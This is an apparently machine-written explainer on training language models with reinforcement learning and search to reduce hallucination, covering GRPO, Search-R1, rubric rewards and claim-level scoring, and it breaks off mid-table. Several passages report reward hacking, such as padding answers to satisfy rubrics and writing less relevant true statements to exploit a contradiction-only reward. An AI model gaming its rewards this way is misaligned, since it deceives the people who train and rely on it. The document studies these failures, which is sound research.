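# Reinforcement learning with search to make language models factually reliable from memory

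## The problem and the training method

Reinforcement learning with search is a family of methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Either the model uses a search engine while it answers, or the grader uses one to check what the model wrote. Developers use these methods to make models state fewer falsehoods. Some also want the improvement to last when the model answers from memory, without a search engine.

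The same model can be much more accurate with web search than without it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed since its training data ended, both with web search and without any tools. One question was "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Silva, a footballer, moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid in 2026, after the cutoff. Excluding questions it declined to answer, Luna got 188 of 201 right with search (93.5%) and 24 of 103 right without it (23.3%).

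Search corrected the answers without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and hold whatever the model has retained. When a model calls a search tool, the surrounding software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input text. If someone asks Luna about Silva in a new conversation without tools, it has the same outdated weights to work from.

This matters because models don't always search. Many programs call a model with no browsing tool attached, which is why OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists browsing effectively and hallucinating less from internal knowledge as separate training aims. A model that has the tool must still decide to use it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and recorded whether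 each one answered, searched or abstained. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, so the tool worked well when the model used it.

A model can still give an outdated answer after searching. Across seven pooled model configurations, Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in 6.4% of cases where the model read only the result snippets, compared with 1.3% where it opened a page and cited it. Some snippets contained the old value themselves, so not all of these errors came from the model's memory. Searching can also lead a model to miss questions it could answer without it. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without tools, but 8.0 when it could search and the experimenters had removed every document supporting the right answer.

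### Memory, hallucination and consistency

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained parameters without looking anything up. Answering this way is called closed-book answering. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests it separately from answering with search. The closed-book set has 2,104 questions on single facts that appear in Wikipedia, and the search set has 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps. GPT-5 scored 55.8% closed-book and 77.7% with search; Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, these gaps do not measure what search adds. However, the rankings suggest that skill at one is a poor guide to skill at the other, since Claude 4.5 Opus beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points with search but trailed it by more than thirty from memory.

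A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. Researchers commonly distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts text the model has been given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. An extrinsic hallucination, such as a wrong date of birth, contradicts facts about the outside world. The names are slightly confusing, because errors in the model's own memory count as extrinsic.

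Definitions of extrinsic hallucination also vary. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that nobody could verify from the training data. Under that definition, "Manchester City" is not a hallucination, because the training data supported it, even though it is false. It is more useful to users to define hallucination as output that contradicts the world, and a search engine can help check for that.

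The hallucination rate is the share of claims or answers that are false. For long answers, Chen and colleagues divide the number of false claims by the total number of claims. For short questions, they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, so a model can lower its rate by saying "I don't know". Two models with similar accuracy can therefore have very different hallucination rates. In the closed-book test of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and declined to answer 67.6%, while o4-mini answered 20.4% correctly and declined to answer 10.5%. That leaves wrong answers to roughly 16% of the questions for GPT-5 mini and roughly 69% for o4-mini.

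Internal factual consistency has no standard definition. A workable one is that what a model states closed-book should agree with the record and with what the same model states elsewhere. A model can meet either requirement without the other. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, so the replies disagreed with the record and with one another. If the model had answered 15 June every time, its replies would have agreed with one another but not with the record.

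Models commonly answer a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions from four benchmarks without changing their meaning and tested 13 models on them. Average accuracy changed only modestly, but answers to individual questions flipped between right and wrong at rates that reached more than 23%. Often at least one wording produced the correct answer, which suggests that the fact was in the weights and that retrieving it depended on the phrasing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also interprets such failures as signs of unstable recall more than of missing knowledge, while granting that nobody can directly establish what a model "truly" knows. Most studies of training for factuality measure only agreement with the record, so a better score does not show whether the model has also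 stopped contradicting itself.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Language models first learn to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining alone leaves errors about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that a model can't work out from a pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, try to correct these errors.

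*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Each complete response is called a rollout, and rollouts for the same prompt usually differ because the choices are random. A grader, which may be a simple rule or another language model, gives each rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The program then changes the model's weights slightly to make the tokens in well-rewarded rollouts more probable, and repeats the loop with the changed model.

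In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and the trainer supplies only a score, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies text for the model to imitate. The difference is large for factual questions, because a reward of 0 for "15 June" makes the model less likely to give that date next time but does not supply the correct one.

A model that chases reward without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Most versions of the method therefore charge it for moving away from where it started. In symbols, training seeks the model π that maximizes

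E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response generated by π, r(x, y) is the reward, and E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

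For a fixed prompt, the best possible π multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that earn the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other at any β. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 20% of the time, and that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The best π then gives the right answer about 40% of the time with β = 1, and about 65% with β = 0.5. Practitioners choose much smaller values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04, and Chen and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.003. At such values the best π puts nearly all the probability on rewarded answers, though a real training run moves the model only part of the way there.

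The same formula implies that a response with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. In practice, very rare responses are nearly as hard to reinforce, since the grader can only reward what the model writes. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task that rewarded a model only if its response contained a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, was still at zero afterwards.

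When the researchers gave partial credit based on how closely a response resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B improved to nearly 50%. It is hard to see how this would work for an isolated fact such as a birthday, because a nearly right date is still false and there are no intermediate steps to reward.

### Scoring answers against each other

A raw reward does not show whether a rollout was good for its prompt. A reward of 1 on an easy question is unremarkable, and on a hard one it is worth reinforcing. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the results. If the G rollouts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

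A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage is thus the distance of a rollout's reward from the group average, in standard deviations. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more probable and a negative value makes them less so.

Suppose a model answers one question eight times, and two answers earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance, as the usual formula for a sample does, gives +1.62 and −0.54. The published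 formula does not specify which.)

Other splits of the eight rewards give the following advantages:

| Rollouts with reward 1, out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Each answer with the rarer outcome in its group has a larger effect on training. If only one answer in eight is correct, that answer has a strong effect, as does a single mistake. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same.

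GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. It computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and gives no further credit for changes that push the ratio outside a band around 1. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and university partners, gives the example of a 20% band, where a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies. Rare answers therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they earn a reward.

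The last row of the table matters most for factual training. If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to 0 in that case. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a small constant that stabilizes the standard deviation; adding it to the denominator also makes the advantage 0. The reward then doesn't affect the weights. The KL penalty, if switched on, still does, but it only pulls the model back toward its starting point.

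The model learns nothing from a group of eight tries in which it gives the same false birthday every time, or from one in which it is right every time. Groups with no correct answer are common where recall is poor. If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each try, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If it has a 1% chance, that rises to about 92%.

*DAPO* deals with the problem by discarding prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to the rest of the system raised the score on a mathematics competition test from 42 to 50. The filter makes each batch more useful, but it doesn't help with facts the model never gets right, because it discards those prompts too. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting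 point.

### Search in the rollout and search in the reward

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models on short factual questions without a search engine. The model answers from memory, without writing out any reasoning, and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 otherwise. Search can be added to this setup in two places, and where it is added affects what the model learns.

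One place to use search is the rollout. The model writes a query, the software runs it and appends the results to the text, and the model reads them and continues, perhaps with another query. In *OpenFC* (2026), a claim-checking system, the model reasons at each turn and then chooses whether to search, open a page or stop, with a total limit of 30 tool calls. *EAVer* (2026), another fact-checking system, trains its model with a fixed local search engine and then switches to Google for testing, without retraining. That only makes sense if the model is meant to learn to write queries and use whatever comes back.

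The other place to use search is in the reward, as Chen and colleagues do. Before training, they collect web pages relevant to each prompt. During training, the model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, writes its response from memory. A retrieval program then selects the passages from the stored pages that best match the response, and a larger model, the verifier, compares the response with those passages. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. This method can grade biographies and explanations, for which no answer key could list every acceptable statement.

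The model being trained does none of that retrieval. The passages go to the verifier and affect the model's weights only through a reward of 0 or 1. The model's rollouts contain no queries, so the reward does not train it to search. Developers can add a search tool later, but the model will not have learned to use it from this training.

The mathematics is the same wherever the search takes place. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) presents two rewards based on retrieved evidence under one training objective, in which only the reward term r(x, y) changes. One reward gives credit for the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the other is the all-or-nothing reward of Chen and colleagues.

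Where search is used determines which behavior the reward shapes. If a model searches during its rollouts and is rewarded for a correct final answer, it can earn that reward on the Silva question by finding the right page, whatever it would have answered from memory, so nothing in the reward directly penalizes a false memory. When search is used only to compute the reward, the grader scores the model's closed-book statement, and a false statement is penalized whenever the verifier catches it and another rollout in the group does better. The model never sees the page that proved it wrong. It can learn to give a true answer that it already produces some of the time, to leave out a doubtful claim, or to say that it does not know. Learning a fact that is missing from its weights is much harder, because the reward does not state the fact.

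## Training a model to search while it answers

In *WebGPT*, an early system that learned to search, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands such as search, click, scroll and quote. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to imitate, and about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better. A second model learned to predict those judgments, and its predictions served as the reward. Each answer had to cite passages from the pages visited so that the judges could check it. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. This worked better than reinforcement learning, which that version did not use.

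By early 2025, researchers had found they could train models to search without demonstrations or human judgments. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small open models using only a search engine, a set of questions and a reference answer to each. The models are far weaker than current ones, but the training loop is simple enough to follow in full.

### The loop, step by step

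A short instruction tells the model to reason first, then put any search query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. When the model closes a query, the software stops it and passes the query to a retriever, a program that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents (here, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia). The software adds the three best passages to the text, and the model continues. When the model closes an answer, the rollout ends. If it does neither, the software inserts a line saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink. The experimenters capped the number of actions at four.

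A rule then compares the final answer with the reference answer:

r = 1 if the two match exactly, and r = 0 otherwise

This is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning, the queries or the number of searches.

One of the published examples is the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two steps, identifying the singer and then finding her birthplace. The trained model first searched for "Curious fragrance information", and the retriever returned a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi. A third search, for the location of McComb, only confirmed the state. The model answered "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference, so the reward is 1. A model trained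 on the same questions without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston", for a reward of 0.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the third query in the successful rollout gets as much credit as the second, although the model already had the answer by the time it made the third. The reward doesn't penalize searches, so it does little to discourage needless ones.

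Jin and colleagues obtained their main results with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that relies on a second network. GRPO learned faster in their tests, but its reward collapsed in long runs.

### Why the update skips the retrieved text

A search rollout mixes text from two sources. The model writes the reasoning, the queries and the answer, while the software inserts the passages. In the perfume example the passages make up most of the text. GRPO as described so far would give all of it the same advantage, so the trainer has to exclude the passages from the update. This is called masking. If J_t is the term that token t contributes to the training objective, the masked objective for one rollout is

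J = Σ I_t · J_t / Σ I_t

where I_t is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the software inserted it. The KL penalty uses the same mask.

Without the mask, the successful perfume rollout would make the model more likely to write out the Wikipedia passage, including the "golden Anjou pear" in its list of scents. A failed rollout would make the model less likely to write out the passages it retrieved, even if they were entirely true. Neither change would help the model search, because the model does not choose what the retriever returns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the error as training a model to predict the search engine's output as if that were the model's own choice.

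In the Search-R1 experiments, leaving out the mask lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 43.1% to 34.3%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 30.3% to 26.2%. A developer might not notice the error, because 34.3% is still better than the 7-billion-parameter model scored with ordinary retrieval. The guide recommends having the training code check the mask automatically, for instance by confirming that it has exactly one entry per token.

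Because the passages are masked, the update does not train the model to reproduce them, so the model does not directly store their facts. The update does cover the model's own restatements, such as a line of reasoning that says Spears was born in McComb. But the model wrote that line with the passage in its input, so the training mainly reinforces reading the fact from the passage rather than recalling it without the passage.

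### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues trained on questions from two datasets and tested on seven, five of which the model had not trained on. These are the average exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answering directly from memory | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Retrieving passages once, then answering | 30.4% |
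| Search-R1 without masking | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Search-R1 improved on one-time retrieval by about 41% in relative terms. The gap was wider on Bamboogle, a small set of hard two-hop questions, where Search-R1 scored 43.2% and one-time retrieval scored 20.8%. One-time retrieval uses the question as the query, and a question that never names Britney Spears is unlikely to retrieve a page about her birthplace. Reinforcement learning without search also beat direct answers, though part of that gain may come from learning to phrase answers as exact match requires.

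*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, used a very similar method and tested more strictly whether the skill transfers. The researchers trained on 19,938 questions from one dataset, MuSiQue, and tested on that and three others. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on HotpotQA, 47.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.4% on Bamboogle. The best untrained methods, which prompted a model of the same size to retrieve, scored 34.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. The model made steadily more searches per rollout during training. The researchers conclude that it learned a way of reasoning with search that does not depend on particular facts. The evidence supports that within limits, since all four datasets contain short-answer, multi-step questions and every search used the same copy of Wikipedia.

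A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of questions. Training on one question helped very little, and the model averaged 14.3% on the seven datasets. With 100 questions it reached 29.5%, with 1,000 it reached 37.3%, and with 10,000 only 38.4%. A thousand questions cannot contain the facts needed for seven test sets, so most of the improvement must come from learning how to search and use the results.

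### How the search engine shapes what the model learns

The same study compared four retrievers by training a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with each one, then testing each copy with the retriever it had trained on. One returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, which compares passages and queries by meaning, in a fast approximate version and a slower exact one.

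With random passages, the model soon stopped searching. It averaged 24.1%, close to the 27.6% of the earlier model trained without a search engine. With BM25 it searched more as training went on, apparently because it needed several attempts to find something useful, and it reached 35.2%. With E5 it made a moderate number of searches, scoring 37.9% with the approximate version and 43.0% with the exact one. Since the questions and the reward were the same in all four runs, the results suggest that a reward for correct answers teaches a model to search only if searching helps it answer correctly.

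A model must also search successfully some of the time before the reward can reinforce searching. When Jin and colleagues started from a model DeepSeek had specialized for reasoning, it rarely produced a correctly formatted query early in training. Its training collapsed under GRPO, and it averaged 10.0%, compared with 42.0% for a general-purpose model of the same size. Clay and colleagues found the same limit with their film quotation.

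Small rewards for correct formatting can help with this. The researchers gave partial credit to rollouts that used the markers properly even if the answer was wrong. This raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average from 30.3% to 38.9% under PPO, but barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's. They also tried a process reward, which scores intermediate steps, by giving extra credit to rollouts with a wrong answer if the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages. That did not help reliably, and under PPO it lowered the smaller model's average from 38.9% to 34.0%. They argue that this is because good queries already lead to correct answers, so the outcome reward is enough to encourage them.

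Changing the search engine after training had a larger effect than most of these adjustments. The model trained with BM25 scored 28.0% on Bamboogle when it used BM25 and 49.6% when it used Google. On a sample of short factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA, the same change raised its score from 24.3% to 54.0%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the entire difference came from the search results. A search agent's score therefore depends partly on its search engine, and a high score is little evidence of how well the model would answer without one.

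### Grading answers longer than a name

Exact match can mark even short correct answers wrong. In one Search-R1 example, the model was asked for the title of Weezer's debut album. It correctly answered "Weezer", but exact match scored this as 0 because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album". Such errors are common. On HotpotQA, one ReSearch model scored 43.5% by exact match but 63.6% when GPT-4o mini judged whether its answers meant the same as the references.

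A softer rule is to count shared words. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Chen and colleagues used it as the training reward in ReSearch. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has an F1 of 0.67, which seems fair. But the false answer "Jackson, Mississippi" still has an F1 of 0.5.

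Scoring answers by their wording becomes less reliable as answers get longer. Two correct paragraphs almost never match exactly, and a paragraph with one wrong date shares nearly all its words with the correct version. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long answers using F1 as the reward, search raised its score from 0.437 to 0.504 on the dataset it had trained on. Search made little difference on a second dataset, where the model scored 0.280 without it and 0.275 with it. Since F1 measures overlap in wording, these scores don't measure how many of the statements were true.

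Many developers now use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain, and a language model acts as the verifier that checks each one. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, build the list from individual facts of about 10 to 20 words each. Their program searches for passages relevant to the question, rewrites the query in light of each passage, and repeats until nothing new turns up. It then extracts the facts and marks each one as vital or merely useful. The verifier decides how far the answer states each fact, and the reward is

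R = Σ w_i · v_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is 1 for a vital fact and 0.5 for a useful one, and v_i is 1, 0.5 or 0 for a fact that the answer states fully, partly or not at all. Suppose a question has two vital facts and one useful one. An answer that states the first vital fact fully, the second partly and the useful one not at all earns (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 2.5 = 0.6.

Ma and colleagues trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters to do this checking with little compute. They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which here combines the precision and recall of its judgments rather than measuring shared words. On short HotpotQA answers, exact match scored 0.82 and the verifier alone scored 0.77. Using exact match first, and the verifier only for answers that exact match rejected, scored 0.94. On long research reports, the verifier scored 0.57, close to the 0.61 of a model with 235 billion parameters but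 far from reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the correct labels, so these scores measure agreement with that model. Collecting the facts takes one to two hours per question on average, and the researchers had not yet used the verifier to train a search agent.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train an agent with 8 billion parameters that writes long reports with citations. The agent first imitated about 16,000 research sessions, mostly produced by GPT-5, and then went through reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini applied them. At each step of reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 compared the agent's latest attempts at a question and added criteria to the rubric that separated the better attempts from the worse, including negative criteria for tricks such as copying passages word for word. The program dropped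 any criterion on which all the attempts scored the same.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged 14.9. It had learned to give answers of a few words and does not produce citations, which one of the benchmarks scores, so the comparison mostly confirms that exact-match training does not prepare a model to write reports. Rubric training also takes a lot of compute, with the final run using 27,000 GPU hours.

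Researchers in 2026 have tried to make rubrics easier to produce and more detailed. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained can research and write its own rubrics without help from a stronger model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) creates research tasks with rubrics attached. *RubricEM* (2026) applies rubrics to each stage of the agent's work as well as to the final report. Its agent was trained only on questions that need long answers, but it also did well on questions that need short ones.

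Rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, which is a weakness for factual accuracy. Under the formula above, an answer that states every listed fact earns full marks even if it adds ten false claims. Ma and colleagues' verifier also checks long answers paragraph by paragraph and keeps the best result for each fact, so an answer could state a fact in one paragraph, contradict it in another and still get full credit.

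*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the pre-training-run model's answers when they did not. The gains were mostly in criteria such as completeness, which an answer can satisfy by including more. A stronger verifier did not solve the problem, because the rubric left out important ways for an answer to be bad.

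### Right answers without evidence

Some reward designs also score an answer's sources. Shao and colleagues, for example, add a separate reward for citations that support the agent's claims. But Nakano and colleagues warned that requiring references encourages a model to pick ones that judges will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

An exact-match reward does not depend on where the model got its information. In one Search-R1 example, the question is whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. The model first searched for both names together and got a passage about Hoyer. Its second search found Henry's date of birth, 13 September 1949. Its third, for Hoyer's birth year, returned the same passage as the first. The published excerpt of that passage contains no date of birth, but the model wrote that it had "found out" that Hoyer was born on 7 December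 1973, and correctly answered that Henry was older. The reward is 1 whether the date came from the part of the passage that the paper omits or, as is also possible, from the model's memory.

In another example, the question is which award a book based on the 2008 magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" was a finalist for. Each of the model's three searches returned a passage about the article, and the published excerpts don't mention an award. The model answered "National Magazine Award", which exact match scores as 0 because the reference answer is "Pulitzer Prize". If it had guessed "Pulitzer Prize" after reading the same passages, it would have received a reward of 1, and training would have reinforced the guess as strongly as an answer taken from a page.

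## Rewarding the share of claims that check out

A rubric can miss false claims that its list doesn't cover. Claim-level scoring instead uses a program to split the answer itself into short claims, search for evidence on each one, and calculate the share that the evidence supports.

### How the score works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed this as a way to test models, not to train them. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse, since 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The score of an answer y is

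f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a sample biography that opens "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, France, is a renowned flutist". The sentence contains three atomic claims, and only the birthplace is correct. Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello, so the sentence scores 1/3.

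FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well, so Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 individuals. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check, so the researchers also built an automatic version, in which one model lists the facts and another compares each with retrieved passages.

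Most answers contain more unverifiable material than biographies do, so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. Its extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbors so that it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names. *VERISCORE* then searches Google for each claim, and a model compares the claim with the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

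### Where the checking goes wrong

Splitting text into claims is difficult. Human raters preferred Song and colleagues' claims to those of SAFE, a similar method that extracts everything, in 93% of judgments. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number". It also split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

Trivial claims like these distort the score because every claim counts equally. Suppose a model writes that Bernardo Silva, a Portuguese footballer, plays for Manchester City. Poor splitting could produce four claims: Silva is Portuguese, is a footballer, plays for a club, and plays for Manchester City. The answer scores 0.75, although the club, the only thing the user asked about, is wrong. Splitting can also lose meaning. One answer stated that a karate victory in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation.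 A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

The search often finds nothing useful. When annotators checked 320 claims against Google results, the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3%. Taking all the results together, the annotators judged 176 claims supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category. The evidence contradicted only about 6% of the 144 claims in that category, and the rest could be true or false.

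If a source is thorough, a claim's absence from it is some evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that seven were unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention them. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Neither Faye's page nor the film's mentions the other, which is a fairly good reason to doubt the claim. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which could easily be true without appearing in an encyclopedia.

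Rewarding a model with a score that counts unsupported claims as false encourages it to write what a search snippet will confirm. An answer with ten true claims, two of them too obscure to find, scores 0.8, the same as an answer with eight supported claims and two false ones. Song and colleagues found that supported claims tended to resemble encyclopedia text, while many unsupported ones needed expertise or reasoning across several documents. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a reward that counted only contradicted claims as errors, their model exploited it by writing true statements that were less relevant to the question.

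Evidence can also be wrong or out of date. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe misinformation and stale pages as a central problem for models that search the live web. They trained a model to restrict its queries to trusted sites or recent dates. VeriScore searches Google for the claim without such restrictions, so a page from 2025 could "support" the claim that Silva plays for Manchester City. Even Wikipedia contradicted itself in one of the 30 cases that Min and colleagues examined.

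The verifier also makes errors. The best open model that Song and colleagues trained as a verifier reached an F1 of 0.841 against human labels. (The task is hard for people too. All three annotators agreed on 82% of a sample of 50 claims.) In tests by Min and colleagues, a small verifier that read retrieved passages gave ChatGPT a score of 75.4%, which was 17 points too high. Combining it with a second method, which estimates how probable the wording of each fact is, brought the estimate to within half a point. However, the same combination underestimated PerplexityAI's score by almost 10 points.

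That half-point error is less reassuring for training than it looks. ChatGPT verified individual facts more accurately than the combined method, but most of its errors were accepting facts that the source didn't support. The combined method's errors went both ways and mostly canceled out. That is enough for ranking models on thousands of facts, but GRPO compares a handful of answers to one question, so a few wrong verdicts can determine which answer it reinforces.

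Checking is also slow and expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 responses, or about $2.60 each, using commercial models for extraction and verification. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured 198 seconds per response for FActScore and 235 for VeriScore, which also had to read about 336,000 tokens. Running the steps in parallel cut both to about 11 seconds, but computing FActScore rewards still took 1,056 seconds per training step. The researchers reduced this to 127 seconds by replacing the live searches with trained reward models and checklists prepared in advance. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt to speed up checking.

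### From ranked pairs to a live reward

Slow checking matters less with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), because the checking can happen just once, before training. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Researchers call the method offline because the model doesn't write new answers during training.

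Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with FActScore, and marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as better. On people outside the training set, the tuned model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, the standard chat version of the same model. On medical questions, it was 40% lower. The method needs good reference texts, which many subjects lack.

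They also tried a ranking that needs no reference text. A program turned each claim into a question, put it to the model 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. This is close to rewarding the model for giving consistent answers. The ranking didn't work quite as well as the one that used reference text. Of the methods they compared, only training on FActScore rankings both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones.

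Since models write more accurately with search, it might seem better to use search-assisted answers as the preferred examples. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this on biographies with Llama-2 7B:

| Model | FActScore |
|---|---|
| Before tuning, from memory | 39.1% |
| Before tuning, with retrieved passages | 55.4% |
| After DPO, preferring the better of its own answers | 41.6% |
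| After DPO, preferring answers written with retrieval to its own | 23.5% |

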